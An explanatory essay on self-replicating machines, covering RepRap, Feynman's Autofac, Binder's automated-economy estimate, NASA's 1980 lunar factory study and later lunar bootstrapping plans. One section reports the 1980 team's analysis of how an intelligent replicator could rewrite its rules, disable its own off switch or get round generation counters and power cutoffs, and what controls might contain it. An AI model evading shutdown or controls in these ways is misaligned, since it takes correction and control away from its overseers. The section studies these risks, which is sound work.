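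price > cost of plastic and wear + value of the owner's time.

As more people print sets of parts, the price falls, until people with better things to do stop printing them. The article is based on its author's experience, not a survey, and readers who commented on it disagreed about how common copying was. One had printed parts for about a dozen printers but had found in the previous couple of years that making more was no longer worth the money.

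Replicated printers also had to compete with mass-produced ones. By 2016, Hackaday reported, a complete mass-produced machine based on RepRap cost less than the parts for a replicated one. Bowyer argues in his essay that the first machine's price does not matter, because every later one costs only its materials and assembly. But a factory can reduce both of those costs, since it buys motors by the thousand and assembles printers much faster than a hobbyist can.

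Bowyer expected the design to evolve so that owners would gradually have to buy fewer parts. Instead, designers replaced the awkward frames of threaded rod with aluminium beams and large sheets of metal, which were cheap to order from China and made the printers easier to calibrate. Some later designers abandoned replicability altogether. This was artificial selection by people who wanted good prints and little maintenance.

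Hackaday concluded that RepRap had succeeded by spreading designs rather than machines. This seems fair, since the project started the market for cheap 3D printers, but its openness has not lasted well. In July 2025 Josef Průša, whose company grew out of RepRap, declared that open hardware in 3D printing was dead. He blamed Chinese companies for patenting "every little variation" of existing methods, according to Fabbaloo's *Josef Průša Declares Open Hardware Desktop 3D Printing "Dead"* (2025). He also blamed subsidies that followed China's decision in 2020 to make 3D printing a strategic industry, according to TechRadar's *Prusa CEO declares "open hardware desktop 3D printing is dead"*. Průša competes with these companies, so he is not a neutral witness, but Chinese manufacturers did ship more than 90% of the world's entry-level printers in 2025, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial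 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth*. The exports reported in *China Exported 2.46 Million 3D Printers in Four Months* for the start of 2026 come to about 20,000 printers a day, more than four times the number of RepRaps that existed in 2010.

Bowyer still expects some production to return to the home. He compares it to laundry, which people once did by hand, then sent to a town laundry, and now do at home by machine. He thinks home production can beat economies of scale if it is cheap and needs little attention. The comparison works for goods such as combs and gate hinges, but it doesn't extend to printers that make printers, because washing machines don't make other washing machines. Home printers might well replace some factories while still being made in factories themselves.

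### An AI machinist

Engineers have long known that a machine shop can make every part of another machine shop, given steel, a machinist and enough time. In 2024 Carl Feynman argued in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* that AI could take the machinist's place. If human attention is what limits replication, replacing the machinist could remove that limit.

Feynman's "Autofac", named after a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick, is a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall and machine tools a fifth of the usual size, including a mill, a lathe, a grinder and an oven for hardening steel. It also has attachments for making ball bearings and winding motors, parts that RepRap owners had to buy. To copy itself, it would take in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, build a second shed against its own wall,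 and fill it with machinery. Feynman expected each Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wore out.

The AI would run mostly in a distant data centre, which many Autofacs could share. Feynman thought that the vision-language models of 2024, which interpret images as well as text, were poor at arithmetic, long-term planning and precise control. He assigned these jobs to ordinary software: a calculator, a project planner that kept track of thousands of tasks, and the programs that already turn a drawing into movements of a machine tool. The model would still have to clamp parts in place, detect problems and change the plan. It could refer any problem it couldn't solve to a person.

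To estimate the copying time, Feynman took the price of the tools in a machine shop, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as machinists' wages. This gave about one year of work for one machinist, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments. Tools at a fifth of the size move a fifth as far for each cut, so at the same speed they finish five times sooner. The robot works day and night, which makes it about four times faster, but it is clumsy, which makes it half as fast:

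1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks.

The first adjustment is questionable because, although smaller tools have shorter distances to move, the AI does not notice a problem or work out a remedy any sooner. Without that adjustment, a copy takes six months. The machinist-year may also be too low, even though accounting for transport, marketing and profit, which Feynman leaves out, would reduce it. The price of a lathe reflects the efficiency of a factory that mass-produces lathes with specialised equipment. A small general workshop making one of everything would probably need many more hours. Feynman acknowledges that he may have overlooked some highly productive machine that toolmakers use.

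Even so, the main objection to RepRap does not apply to the Autofac, because its owner's time no longer limits its growth. Between copies, it could also earn money making custom metal parts, for which there is already a market. But an Autofac that spends five weeks making a copy earns nothing in that time. Copying is worthwhile only if the supplies and lost income cost less than a new Autofac from a factory. Copying a RepRap stopped meeting that condition once factories started making printers, and Feynman does not explain why factories would not start making Autofacs.

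Feynman's longer-term plan is to put an Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic and let it multiply. There would be about a thousand after one year (ten doublings) and a billion after three (thirty doublings). The Autofacs would build windmills and a steel mill, so people would eventually have to supply only a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics and other non-steel parts for each new machine. Feynman estimates from the US economy that an Autofac needs 92% steel by weight, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. By those percentages, the pack would weigh closer to five kilograms than one, unless the Autofacs could make their own lubricant.

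The plan faces the same limits as any growth that relies on imports. Half of the billion packs would have to arrive during the last five weeks, at about 15 million a day. A billion Autofacs, at three kilowatts each, would also need three terawatts of electricity, close to the world's present consumption. Spread over the 400,000 square kilometres that Feynman allows, that is 7.5 watts per square metre, while large wind farms usually produce less than three. The exponential phase would therefore end well before a billion, though even a few million automated machine shops would be a remarkable result.

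### Robots that build robots

Feynman remarks that the smallest technological system that can really reproduce itself is the whole economy. Some researchers have taken this literally and asked how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the most detailed estimate. Binder assumes that AI can do any work people can do, including controlling robots, but that there is no other new technology.

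Binder's data come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from companion tables of the equipment and buildings they own. Von Neumann, in work separate from his automata, had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. In a simplified form, the calculation looks for output levels x and a growth rate g for which

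x = Ax + (g + d)Bx.

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials each uses up per unit of output, B gives the machines (including robots) and buildings each needs, and d is the rate at which they wear out. The left side is everything the economy makes, and the right side is what it uses up, replaces and adds. Nothing remains for consumers, so g is an upper limit for that technology.

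Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Making the robots and computer chips ten times more expensive barely changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. If people consumed half of what the economy produced, output would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four-fifths, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories than that would be pointless because there is nobody to work in them.

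This is probably the best available answer to Dyson's question. On Binder's account, every copy a replicator makes still uses steel, power and machine time, but labour becomes something the economy can manufacture. The transition in Binder's model is less dramatic than the headline figure because there are few robots at first. Electricity production would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Manufactured goods would at first become more expensive, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery.

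Other estimates are much shorter. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous replicators take over, and finally machines build things atom by atom. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from the same organisation, pointed out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. Flies show that physics allows very fast replication, but they eat food that other organisms have made.

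The same consideration partly explains why Feynman's figure is five weeks and Binder's is a year. Feynman's figure covers only a machine shop, which gets its steel and electricity from outside. Binder's economy also has to build the mines, steelworks, power stations and factory buildings, which all need a great deal of capital. A replicator can usually double faster if its surroundings supply more, so doubling times are comparable only between systems that receive similar supplies.

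One objection Binder considers is that some jobs will resist automation. He replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, those who lose their other work can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold, or about four doublings, before labour runs short. This assumes people can learn the remaining tasks quickly. If the tasks required ten years' training, labour would run short much sooner. Binder also thinks that slow adoption and regulation would cause delay, but that competition between countries would make a permanent halt very difficult. He expects oil to be the only natural resource that runs short. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

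Another doubt is that Binder's fastest growth requires owners to use nearly all their machines to make more machines, whereas RepRap owners mostly made other things. Binder expects companies and governments to reinvest because those that do not will fall behind their rivals. This is plausible for governments that fear each other's armies, and hobbyists faced no such pressure. But the growth rate then depends on political choices as well as on technology.

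All of this depends on robots that can do skilled manual work. Binder argues that the hardware has been good enough for decades, since industrial arms are stronger and more precise than human ones, and people have used remote-controlled manipulators for delicate work since the 1940s. The hardware lacked a cheap controller. Two of the weaknesses Feynman listed in 2024, arithmetic and long-term planning, matter much less now that AI systems produce original mathematical proofs and write most of the code at leading AI companies. Progress in manual dexterity is harder to judge. Feynman's example of what robots could do in 2024 was folding laundry, and Binder's examples in August 2026 were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Neither writer describes a robot that has made a working machine tool from castings.

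A robot does not have to be perfect to do that, because it can try again or ask for help. But it must eventually need help very rarely. Suppose a copy takes 3,000 tasks and the AI needs a person for one in every thousand. The first Autofac would need help three times, but in the last five weeks of Feynman's plan, the Autofacs would need it about 1.6 billion times. He proposes sharing each answer with all the machines so that none has to ask again. This would mean updating the AI model while it works, and he says he is not sure how to do that.

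## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

Ships could bring an Autofac the parts it cannot make, even on Baffin Island. Freight to the Moon costs far more, so a factory that grew from local rock would save far more money there. In 1980 a small team at a NASA summer study tried to find out whether such a factory was feasible.

In June 1979 Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, attended a workshop on the agency's long-term future at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where he spent most of his time with a group on advanced automation. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon for power satellites. A 100-tonne plant that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years. A self-replicating plant of the same mass would need less than 20 years, because it would first build copies of itself.

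This comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would rely on a single ordinary plant. Three hundred of them would also finish in 20 years, but they would weigh 30,000 tonnes and cost $300 billion, at the group's estimate of $1 billion for the initial investment. In a speech that September, Frosch likewise said that a self-sufficient space industry would cost hundreds of billions of dollars unless machines could build it by copying themselves. He credited this approach to Freeman Dyson.

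NASA ran the summer study with the American Society for Engineering Education at the University of Santa Clara in California, from 23 June to 29 August 1980, for under $1 million. According to Robert Freitas, a participant who was about to publish a design for a self-reproducing interstellar probe, the leaders had informally decided to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but in the third week Frosch joined the discussions and insisted that somebody work on it. Freitas and three others then left a team on space materials to form their own. The others were Richard Laing, a theorist who had shown how a machine could copy itself by self-inspection; Georg von Tiesenhausen of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, who had helped develop the V-2 rocket in wartime Germany; and Rodger Cliff, who worked on control systems for automated factories. Freitas disputes the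 official administrative report, according to which all the teams existed from the start.

The team's chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), appeared in the study's final report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The team thought that fully autonomous replicators made less sense on Earth, where industrial societies already reproduce their machinery with people's help. Keeping people alive on the Moon is expensive, so machines that can do without them are worth more there. Even in space, the team recommended replication only when a job needs many similar products and would take too long by other means, and the site has enough raw materials and room.

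### The 100-tonne seed

The seed would land as a package and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. The team chose the mass of 100 tonnes before adding up the components. It was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and Frosch had already used the figure in public. It also lay between estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories and the 433 tonnes of the seed in Freitas's probe design. The component estimates then came out as follows:

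| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1 | Not given |
| Five paving robots | 12 | Up to 10 |
| Two mining robots | 4.4 | Up to 10 |
| Chemical plant | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Machinery for making parts | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Canopy of solar cells | 22 | Supplies the rest |
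| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

The team considered the design tentatively feasible because 100 tonnes falls within the estimated range for the total mass. This is weak support because the range is so wide: the machinery for making parts might weigh anywhere from 137 kilograms to 20 tonnes. The total also leaves out three tonnes that the team listed separately for making electronics.

The team settled on a nominal power requirement of 1.7 megawatts. The solar canopy would cover the whole disc, three or four metres above the floor. With the Sun directly overhead, about 16 megawatts of sunlight falls on a disc of that size. Cells that are 15% efficient, the figure the team assumed for another design, would turn this into about 2.4 megawatts. That meets the nominal requirement but is only about a fifth of the upper estimate.

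The computing estimates have aged much better. The team estimated that the control system would need about 16 gigabits to operate the factory and 272 gigabits (34 gigabytes) to describe it. They allowed at most a trillion bits for the whole replication program, a hundred times their figure for the human genome. A memory of that size was at the limit of technology in 1980, but an ordinary phone can now hold as much.

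Setting up the seed would take a year of work. The team counted each working year as two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the two-week lunar night. Robots would put up a temporary solar array and the first three beacons, level the ground, and start paving. Each paving robot would use two mirrors, 5.4 metres across, to focus sunlight on the soil and melt it into slabs a metre square and three centimetres thick. Each slab would take eight and a half hours, and the disc would need about 10,000 slabs. As the floor spread, other robots would install the computer at the centre, the canopy above it, and then the factory's machinery.

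### From lunar soil to finished part

The mining robots, which are front-end loaders, would dig a ring-shaped pit two or three metres deep around the factory and carry the soil to a hopper. One copy of the factory would require about 4,000 tonnes of soil, so each of the two loaders would have to bring 1.8 tonnes every eight hours for a working year. On the way back, they would carry waste to refill the pit, and the factory could later expand over the filled ground. Their access road would be a wedge that widens towards the edge of the disc, so that growth would not cut off the machinery inside.

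In the chemical plant, magnets pull out the metallic iron, which makes up about 0.5% of the soil. The plant then suspends powdered soil in a liquid and applies a voltage. It can adjust the acidity so that one chosen mineral has no net charge and stays in place while most others drift away. Researchers had already done this with simulated lunar soil. Hydrofluoric acid and other chemicals then break down the minerals into the elements and compounds that the factory needs.

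Solar furnaces would melt basalt, iron and aluminium for casting. A robot would make the moulds, and lasers would cut and finish parts that had to be precise. To limit the number of materials, the designers used basalt wherever they could, since it is melted lunar soil and about as strong as cast iron. It would be used for floors and many machine parts, and basalt fibres would insulate the aluminium wiring and form the paving robots' tyres.

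Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots fit them together and inspect the results, and mobile robots install the new machines at the edge of the disc. The factory therefore grows outwards as a single plant, although it could also build complete seeds and send them elsewhere.

All this would need much better software than existed in 1980, which the team expected to take two or three decades to develop. The radio beacons would avoid some of the difficulty by letting robots find their position to within a centimetre without recognising the landscape. The loaders would still need cameras, because their own digging would keep changing the ground. The team proposed controlling them with an expert system, a program that applies rules written down by specialists. They based its size on PROSPECTOR, an ore-finding program that used about 1,000 facts, and assumed that digging would take no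 more than 10,000.

That now looks like a serious underestimate of how much a robot must know to cope with rocks, jams and broken machinery. AI systems that learn from examples have made the general goal more plausible than it was in 1980, though using a different approach. Skilled manual repair is still one of their less certain abilities.

### Closure and the scarce elements

To see whether lunar soil could supply the raw materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each element. If an element makes up a share O of the finished factory and a share I of the soil, and the plant recovers a fraction E of it, then each kilogram of factory requires

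R = O / (E × I)

kilograms of soil. The team assumed that the plant recovers 93% of every element. Carbon makes up only 104 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was 1% carbon would need about 103 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The plant can extract several elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest R determines the total.

The answer depends mostly on which elements the designers allow themselves:

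| Composition of the factory | Elements | Soil needed per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| The mix that US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A shorter list based on US consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own list for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply 90% of the material, so most of the digging would be for the remaining 10%. If the factory used the full range of industrial elements, replication would take 100 to 1,000 years. The team therefore concluded that designers should either avoid rare elements or import the last 5 to 10% from Earth.

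Oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium together make up more than 80% of the soil. The scarce elements include several that the chemical plant cannot do without. At the team's rate of recovery, 4,000 tonnes of soil would yield approximately:

| Element | Share of the soil (parts per million) | Yield from 4,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | 174 | 650 kg |
| Carbon | 104 | 390 kg |
| Nitrogen | 95 | 350 kg |
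| Hydrogen | 55 | 200 kg |
| Chlorine | 26 | 95 kg |
| Copper | 14 | 54 kg |
| Boron | 5 | 18 kg |

Copper is the easiest to replace, since aluminium also conducts electricity. Fluorine is a bigger problem because the plant uses hydrofluoric acid to process the soil. If it lost more than about 160 grams of fluorine per tonne of soil, it would lose more than it extracted, and it also has to keep enough to fill the next factory's tanks. The design therefore depends on almost perfect recycling. Hydrogen is less of a worry than it was in 1980, because a NASA probe found water in a permanently dark crater near the Moon's south pole in 2009. A solar-powered factory would have to fetch the water from there.

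The team checked its list of materials by asking whether the factory could make each item from the others. They added whatever was missing and repeated the check until the list was complete. This showed that the factory could obtain every kind of material, but not that it could obtain enough of each. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that a rigorous demonstration would require an element-by-element breakdown of the entire factory.

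Production closure was harder to establish because the team had no complete list of parts. They proposed that designers check, for every subsystem, whether the factory could make all the parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. Designers would add machines to fix each failure. Because these machines might create new gaps, designers would repeat the checks until none remained, then remove any surplus machinery. The team found this procedure cumbersome and did not carry it out for the factory.

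The team relied partly on an argument by von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, a colleague at Marshall. They argued that all existing machines, taken apart, would yield a finite number of kinds of part. Making these parts takes a finite number of operations, and some machines can perform several, so a finite set of machines could make them all. This is true, but a finite set could be as large as the US economy. The team admitted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient set of machines. The seed can work only if that minimum is below 100 tonnes.

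Electronics are the most doubtful item. Three tonnes was very little for a chip factory even in 1980, and the plants that make today's chips are vastly larger. But today's chips do far more for their weight. A memory card weighing less than a gram could hold the seed's 34 gigabytes, so supplying a thousand factories with imported chips would add little to the freight. Advances in electronics since 1980 have therefore made full closure harder but less important.

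### The growth it promised

The team assumed, as a trial value, that a factory would take one working year to copy itself, and estimated the masses of the machines to fit that time. Their growth figures then depend on whether each factory makes its own copy or all the factories work together on one copy at a time. The second method is faster.

| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each works alone (tonnes a year) | Output if all work together (tonnes a year) |
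|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 15 | 30 | 1.6 million | 184 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The team's main claims were that output would reach a million tonnes a year after ten years and would be comparable to that of all the industry on Earth after 18. Both claims come from the right-hand column, and the years are working years. Without cooperation, output after 36 calendar years would be less than 1% of the output in the second claim.

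Perfect cooperation isn't realistic on that scale. After ten working years, more than 12,000 factories would have to work together to finish one 100-tonne copy every 42 minutes. A single growing factory might come close to the faster rate for a while, if each new machine started work as soon as robots installed it, but factories spread across the Moon would spend much of their time moving parts. Even the right-hand column falls short of the capacity Frosch had promised in his speech, which was 20 billion pounds (about nine million tonnes) of aluminium a year after 20 years.

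A one-year copying time is not absurd in itself, since Binder estimates a similar time for an automated economy on Earth. But that economy has hundreds of specialised industries, while the seed would have to do everything with a few general-purpose machines.

The team also estimated how soon an investor would recover the cost. They assumed that the factory grows a thousandfold in 20 years while earning nothing. If I is the annual rate of inflation or interest, and α is the value of a year's output as a fraction of the price of the factory that makes it, the payback time in years after that is

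(1 + I)²⁰ / (1000 × α).

At 10% interest and α = 1, this is about two and a half days. The team considered α = 1 reasonable because the factory makes its own mass in a year. But α measures money, not mass. The first seed would require decades of research and an expensive delivery, while most of its products would be metal and basalt on the Moon, where there are no customers yet. The formula also assumes that a thousandfold increase in supply leaves prices unchanged. The team acknowledged that prices would fall and called for economists to study the problem.

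### The Marshall design and a demonstration on Earth

In July 1980, during the summer study, Marshall issued a design for another kind of lunar replicator. In *Self-replicating systems*, Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) treated replication as a systems engineering problem. They worked out several patterns of growth and a 20-year programme of development and demonstration.

Their factory builds complete copies of itself on new sites instead of expanding like the seed. One plant turns soil into bars, sheets and other stock, and another turns the stock into parts. The parts go either to a production facility, which makes goods, or to a "universal constructor", which builds the next factory. The constructor has mobile units that do the building and a fixed base that holds the master control system. Once a copy is complete, it receives its own control program.

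Each factory would make three copies and then switch to making goods, so growth stops by design. There would be 40 factories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) after three generations if each factory built its three copies at the same time, or 326 after nine rounds if it built them one after another. The summer study's version of this design has a solar power station with an output of tens of gigawatts, thousands of times what the seed would use. The two designs differ this much, despite having roughly the same job, because neither is based on a detailed list of machinery.

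Both groups wanted to begin with something much simpler on Earth. When a member of NASA's advisory council asked why nobody simply programmed a lathe to reproduce itself, W. E. Bradley replied in a note, reprinted in the final report, that a lathe also needs a motor, cutting tools and a machine to sharpen them. He suggested starting with a machine shop in which mobile robots replaced the workers. The shop would make most of the robots' parts but not their computer chips, much like Feynman's Autofac more than 40 years later.

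Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's programme has four phases:

- **Phase A:** A robot arm assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, gives it a copy of the program and switches it on. The copy then does the same.
- **Phase B:** The robots also assemble useful products.
- **Phase C:** The robots receive only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and have to make the parts themselves.
- **Phase D:** They receive only ores and soil.

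The summer team planned the opening demonstration in detail. Robot 1 would build Robot 2 from circuit boards and arm sections, plug in its power cord, copy the software onto a floppy disk, insert the disk and press the start button. Robot 2 would then build Robot 3. The team chose a disk over a cable so that spectators would see separate machines rather than one machine getting bigger. Afterwards, the robots could take each other apart for the next show by following their instructions in reverse.

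The team expected this to take five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million. They found no fundamental obstacle, but robot arms of the time were weak for their weight and hard to assemble by machine, so engineers would have had to redesign them. The Johns Hopkins robot passed a test of this kind in 2003, using only four prefabricated subsystems. No machine, including RepRap, can yet complete Phase C.

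### Machines that could rewrite their own instructions

The team also worried about what an autonomous factory might do. To survive for decades without people, it would have to diagnose faults, repair itself and adapt its programs to unexpected conditions. A machine with those abilities could also change any rules its designers gave it, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being.

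Building the rules into the hardware would not solve this, because a machine that can repair its circuits can also rewire them. Leaving the rules out of the machine's description of itself would not help either, because Laing's work on self-inspection implied that the machine could find the hidden parts. The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee that an intelligent replicator would behave well, any more than they could for a person. They thought that people could teach such machines right and wrong, and that the machines would probably follow a moral code more faithfully than people do, but they gave no evidence for this.

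The team then asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch. They decided that it would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and altering its own hardware. They did not know whether these were enough, and called this an urgent subject for research. The question is more practical now that AI systems routinely write programs.

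Dangerous behaviour could also arise without intelligence. If a change in one factory's program made it reproduce instead of doing its work, its descendants would soon outnumber the others. Selection might also favour machines that helped their relatives, and then machines that got help by imitating relatives. Bradley described how a robot with a faulty program could enter a machine shop and, like a virus, use it only to make more robots with the same fault.

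For large factories, the team proposed two controls. The program could count generations and stop after a set number, and people on Earth could send a signal to cut the main power supply. The second control relies on the factory having a central power supply, unlike an organism, whose cells each produce their own energy. Replicators weighing between 0.1 and 10 tonnes might become too numerous to switch off individually, so the team suggested making them infertile when crowded or building predator machines to dismantle them. The team thought a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population if destruction was much faster than replication. That is true only if the predators start early enough, because a large enough population would add machines faster than the predators could destroy them.

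These controls would work well against a simple factory that multiplied too much by mistake. They would be much less reliable against the intelligent machines that worried the team most, since such a machine could bypass a generation counter or a power switch. The team noted elsewhere in the design that people on Earth could operate the factory by remote control, or let its computer handle routine work while they made the important decisions. This would be safer because the factory could make all its own hardware without having the abilities needed to defeat an off switch. It would give up some closure of information, but the Moon is close enough for radio control to be practical, with a round-trip signal delay of under three seconds.

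### Why nobody built it

The team recommended that NASA start the laboratory demonstration immediately and aim to have a factory operating on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. NASA did neither. Frosch left in 1981, when a new president took office, and according to Freitas and Merkle the new leadership chose not to fund the work. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a formal proposal for a further study, but apparently nothing came of it. Charles Rosen, a robotics pioneer who had advised on earlier space-manufacturing studies, failed to interest the National Science Foundation. In 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

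Freitas and Merkle suspect institutional resistance, and Frosch later recalled that too many other problems had got in the way. Neither account is neutral, since Freitas belonged to the team and Frosch was its patron. Freitas and Merkle also quote the systems engineer George Friedman, who said robotics managers had told him that self-replication was too difficult for the scientific and exploration missions they were planning, would take too long to develop, and "was not necessary anyway".

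For those missions, they were probably right. A rover or a space telescope does not require a million tonnes of material, and replication is worthwhile only when the job is much larger than the seed. The Woods Hole group had begun with such a job, the power satellites, but NASA never built them. Cheaper rockets make a 100-tonne seed easier to deliver, but they also reduce the cost of sending ordinary machinery instead, so they don't clearly strengthen the argument for replication. The team's case still depends on somebody wanting enormous quantities of material in space.

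## Later plans for self-expanding industry on the Moon and self-copying space probes

NASA's 1980 factory would have needed about 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon before it could begin copying itself. Philip Metzger, a physicist then at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, proposed starting with much less. The first machines would not be able to copy themselves, but would develop that ability over several generations. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) estimated that this would take about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of deliveries.

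### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. It consists of a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. People on Earth would control the robots through a virtual copy of the site, so that the radio delay would not interrupt their work.

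The second generation of machines would be worse than the first because the early refinery could make only crude alloys. Metzger and colleagues therefore assume that the new machines would weigh 2.5 times as much as the ones from Earth. They compare these machines to those of the 1700s and expect later generations to improve until they match modern technology. Progress should be faster than it was on Earth, because engineers already know how to make everything and can send up parts that the lunar machines cannot yet make.

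| Generation | Who controls the machines | What the Moon can newly make | Target share of electronics made there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on Earth or at an outpost | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | None |
| 2 and 2.5 | People on Earth | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Only the crudest components |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | Circuit boards, simple fabrics | 90% |
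| 4 | Mostly the machines, under close supervision | Advanced materials, chip-making equipment | 95% |
| 5 | The machines, under loose supervision | Computer chips, whole robots | 99% |
| 6 | The machines, almost entirely | Everything | 100% |

In the main version of the model, a new generation appears every two years. If the printers always work at full speed, people have to land 41 tonnes in total, and the industry ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. If they work at half speed, 12 tonnes are enough, but the industry reaches only 156 tonnes and 60 robots. The slower version needs fewer deliveries because it stays small until it can make its own electronics.

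Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because no set of machines in their plan builds an identical set. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, much as a few factories do for Earth. The industry as a whole could still reproduce. The fifth generation would set aside material for six spacecraft, which would carry 72 tonnes of machinery to the asteroid belt to start a new industry there.

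The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The main model assumes that printers produce 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speed, a generation could take ten years to make the next. Adding printers gives only limited help, because the added printers must also be made for the next generation. A 300-kilogram printer that produces 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own weight, though Metzger and colleagues give three months. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts instead. Sunlight matters even more. Having power 40% of the time instead of 70% reduces the final size of the industry more than tenfold, which favours a few high places near the poles where the Sun rarely sets. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the deliveries double to 83 tonnes, unless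 the programme runs six to eight years longer.

These tests show which numbers matter, but the model is a spreadsheet of masses, energy and production times, and it assumes that robots will be able to build and run each kind of machine when the schedule requires it. Metzger and colleagues also extrapolate a long way, assuming that the industry triples every year after it reaches the asteroids, so that it overtakes US energy use in 11 years and exceeds it a billionfold about two decades later. Supplying that much energy at the asteroids' distance from the Sun would require solar panels with 20% efficiency to cover roughly 180,000 times the surface area of the Earth.

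Metzger was more cautious about costs and breakdowns in 2016 than in 2013. The 2013 paper put the cost of launching 12 tonnes of lunar equipment at about $0.5 billion, but this covered only the trip to low Earth orbit. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, estimated that the equipment would cost $17–60 billion, based on the cost of the International Space Station. He thought the true figure would be lower because factory machinery does not have to meet the standards for carrying people. He also wanted astronauts nearby, because robots were not good enough at diagnosing and repairing other robots. Without people there, he wrote, the model "may prove far too simplistic". The astronauts' outpost would take about 22% of the civil space budgets of the station's partner nations, compared with 2–7% for the equipment.

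The 2016 paper also gives a different result for the faster version, with 42 tonnes growing to as much as 100,000. Metzger says the modelling was meant only to justify a larger study, which nobody had yet funded. The order of events is probably the most useful part of the proposal, and it does not depend on these totals. An outpost could use the first oxygen, metal and spare parts even if the industry could never make computer chips.

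### Printing a motor

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has worked for years on machines that could copy themselves using only lunar materials. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, proposes landing a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it starts making copies.

*Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) gives the economic argument. Ellery assumes that delivering a kilogram to the Moon costs $2 million, so delivering a one-tonne seed costs $2 billion. Spread over a thousand copies, that is $2,000 per kilogram of machinery, and over a million copies it is $2. If each machine builds two others per generation, reaching a million copies takes 13 generations.

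This works only if closure is almost perfect. If 1% of each copy's mass had to come from Earth, the imports alone would cost $20,000 for every kilogram of machinery, however many copies there were. Ellery accordingly calls for nearly 100% closure, and tries to get there by using as few materials, kinds of part and manufacturing processes as possible. The design starts from what the Moon has and finds a use for each material:

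| Material | Source on the Moon | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Pale soil of the lunar highlands | Wire and structural alloys |
| Alumina | The same soil | Crucibles, catalysts, coatings |
| Silica | The same soil | Glass, heat insulation, quartz components |
| Calcium chloride | The same soil, treated with hydrochloric acid | Molten salt for extracting metals |
| Iron | The mineral ilmenite | Magnetic parts such as motor cores |
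| Nickel and cobalt | Buried fragments of metallic asteroids | Alloys |

Ellery's group has tested part of this on Earth. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports turning imitation lunar highland soil into aluminium wire for a 3D printer. Magnets first concentrated the useful mineral. Two rounds of hydrochloric acid separated it into calcium chloride, silica and alumina, and an electric current in molten salt then extracted metal from the alumina. This is progress towards material closure because it makes material for a printer from soil.

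The process needs a lot of chlorine, which is scarce in lunar soil. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, notes that hot, pressurised brine can turn calcium chloride back into hydrochloric acid. A lunar plant would have to do this with very little loss, just as the 1980 design had to recycle its fluorine.

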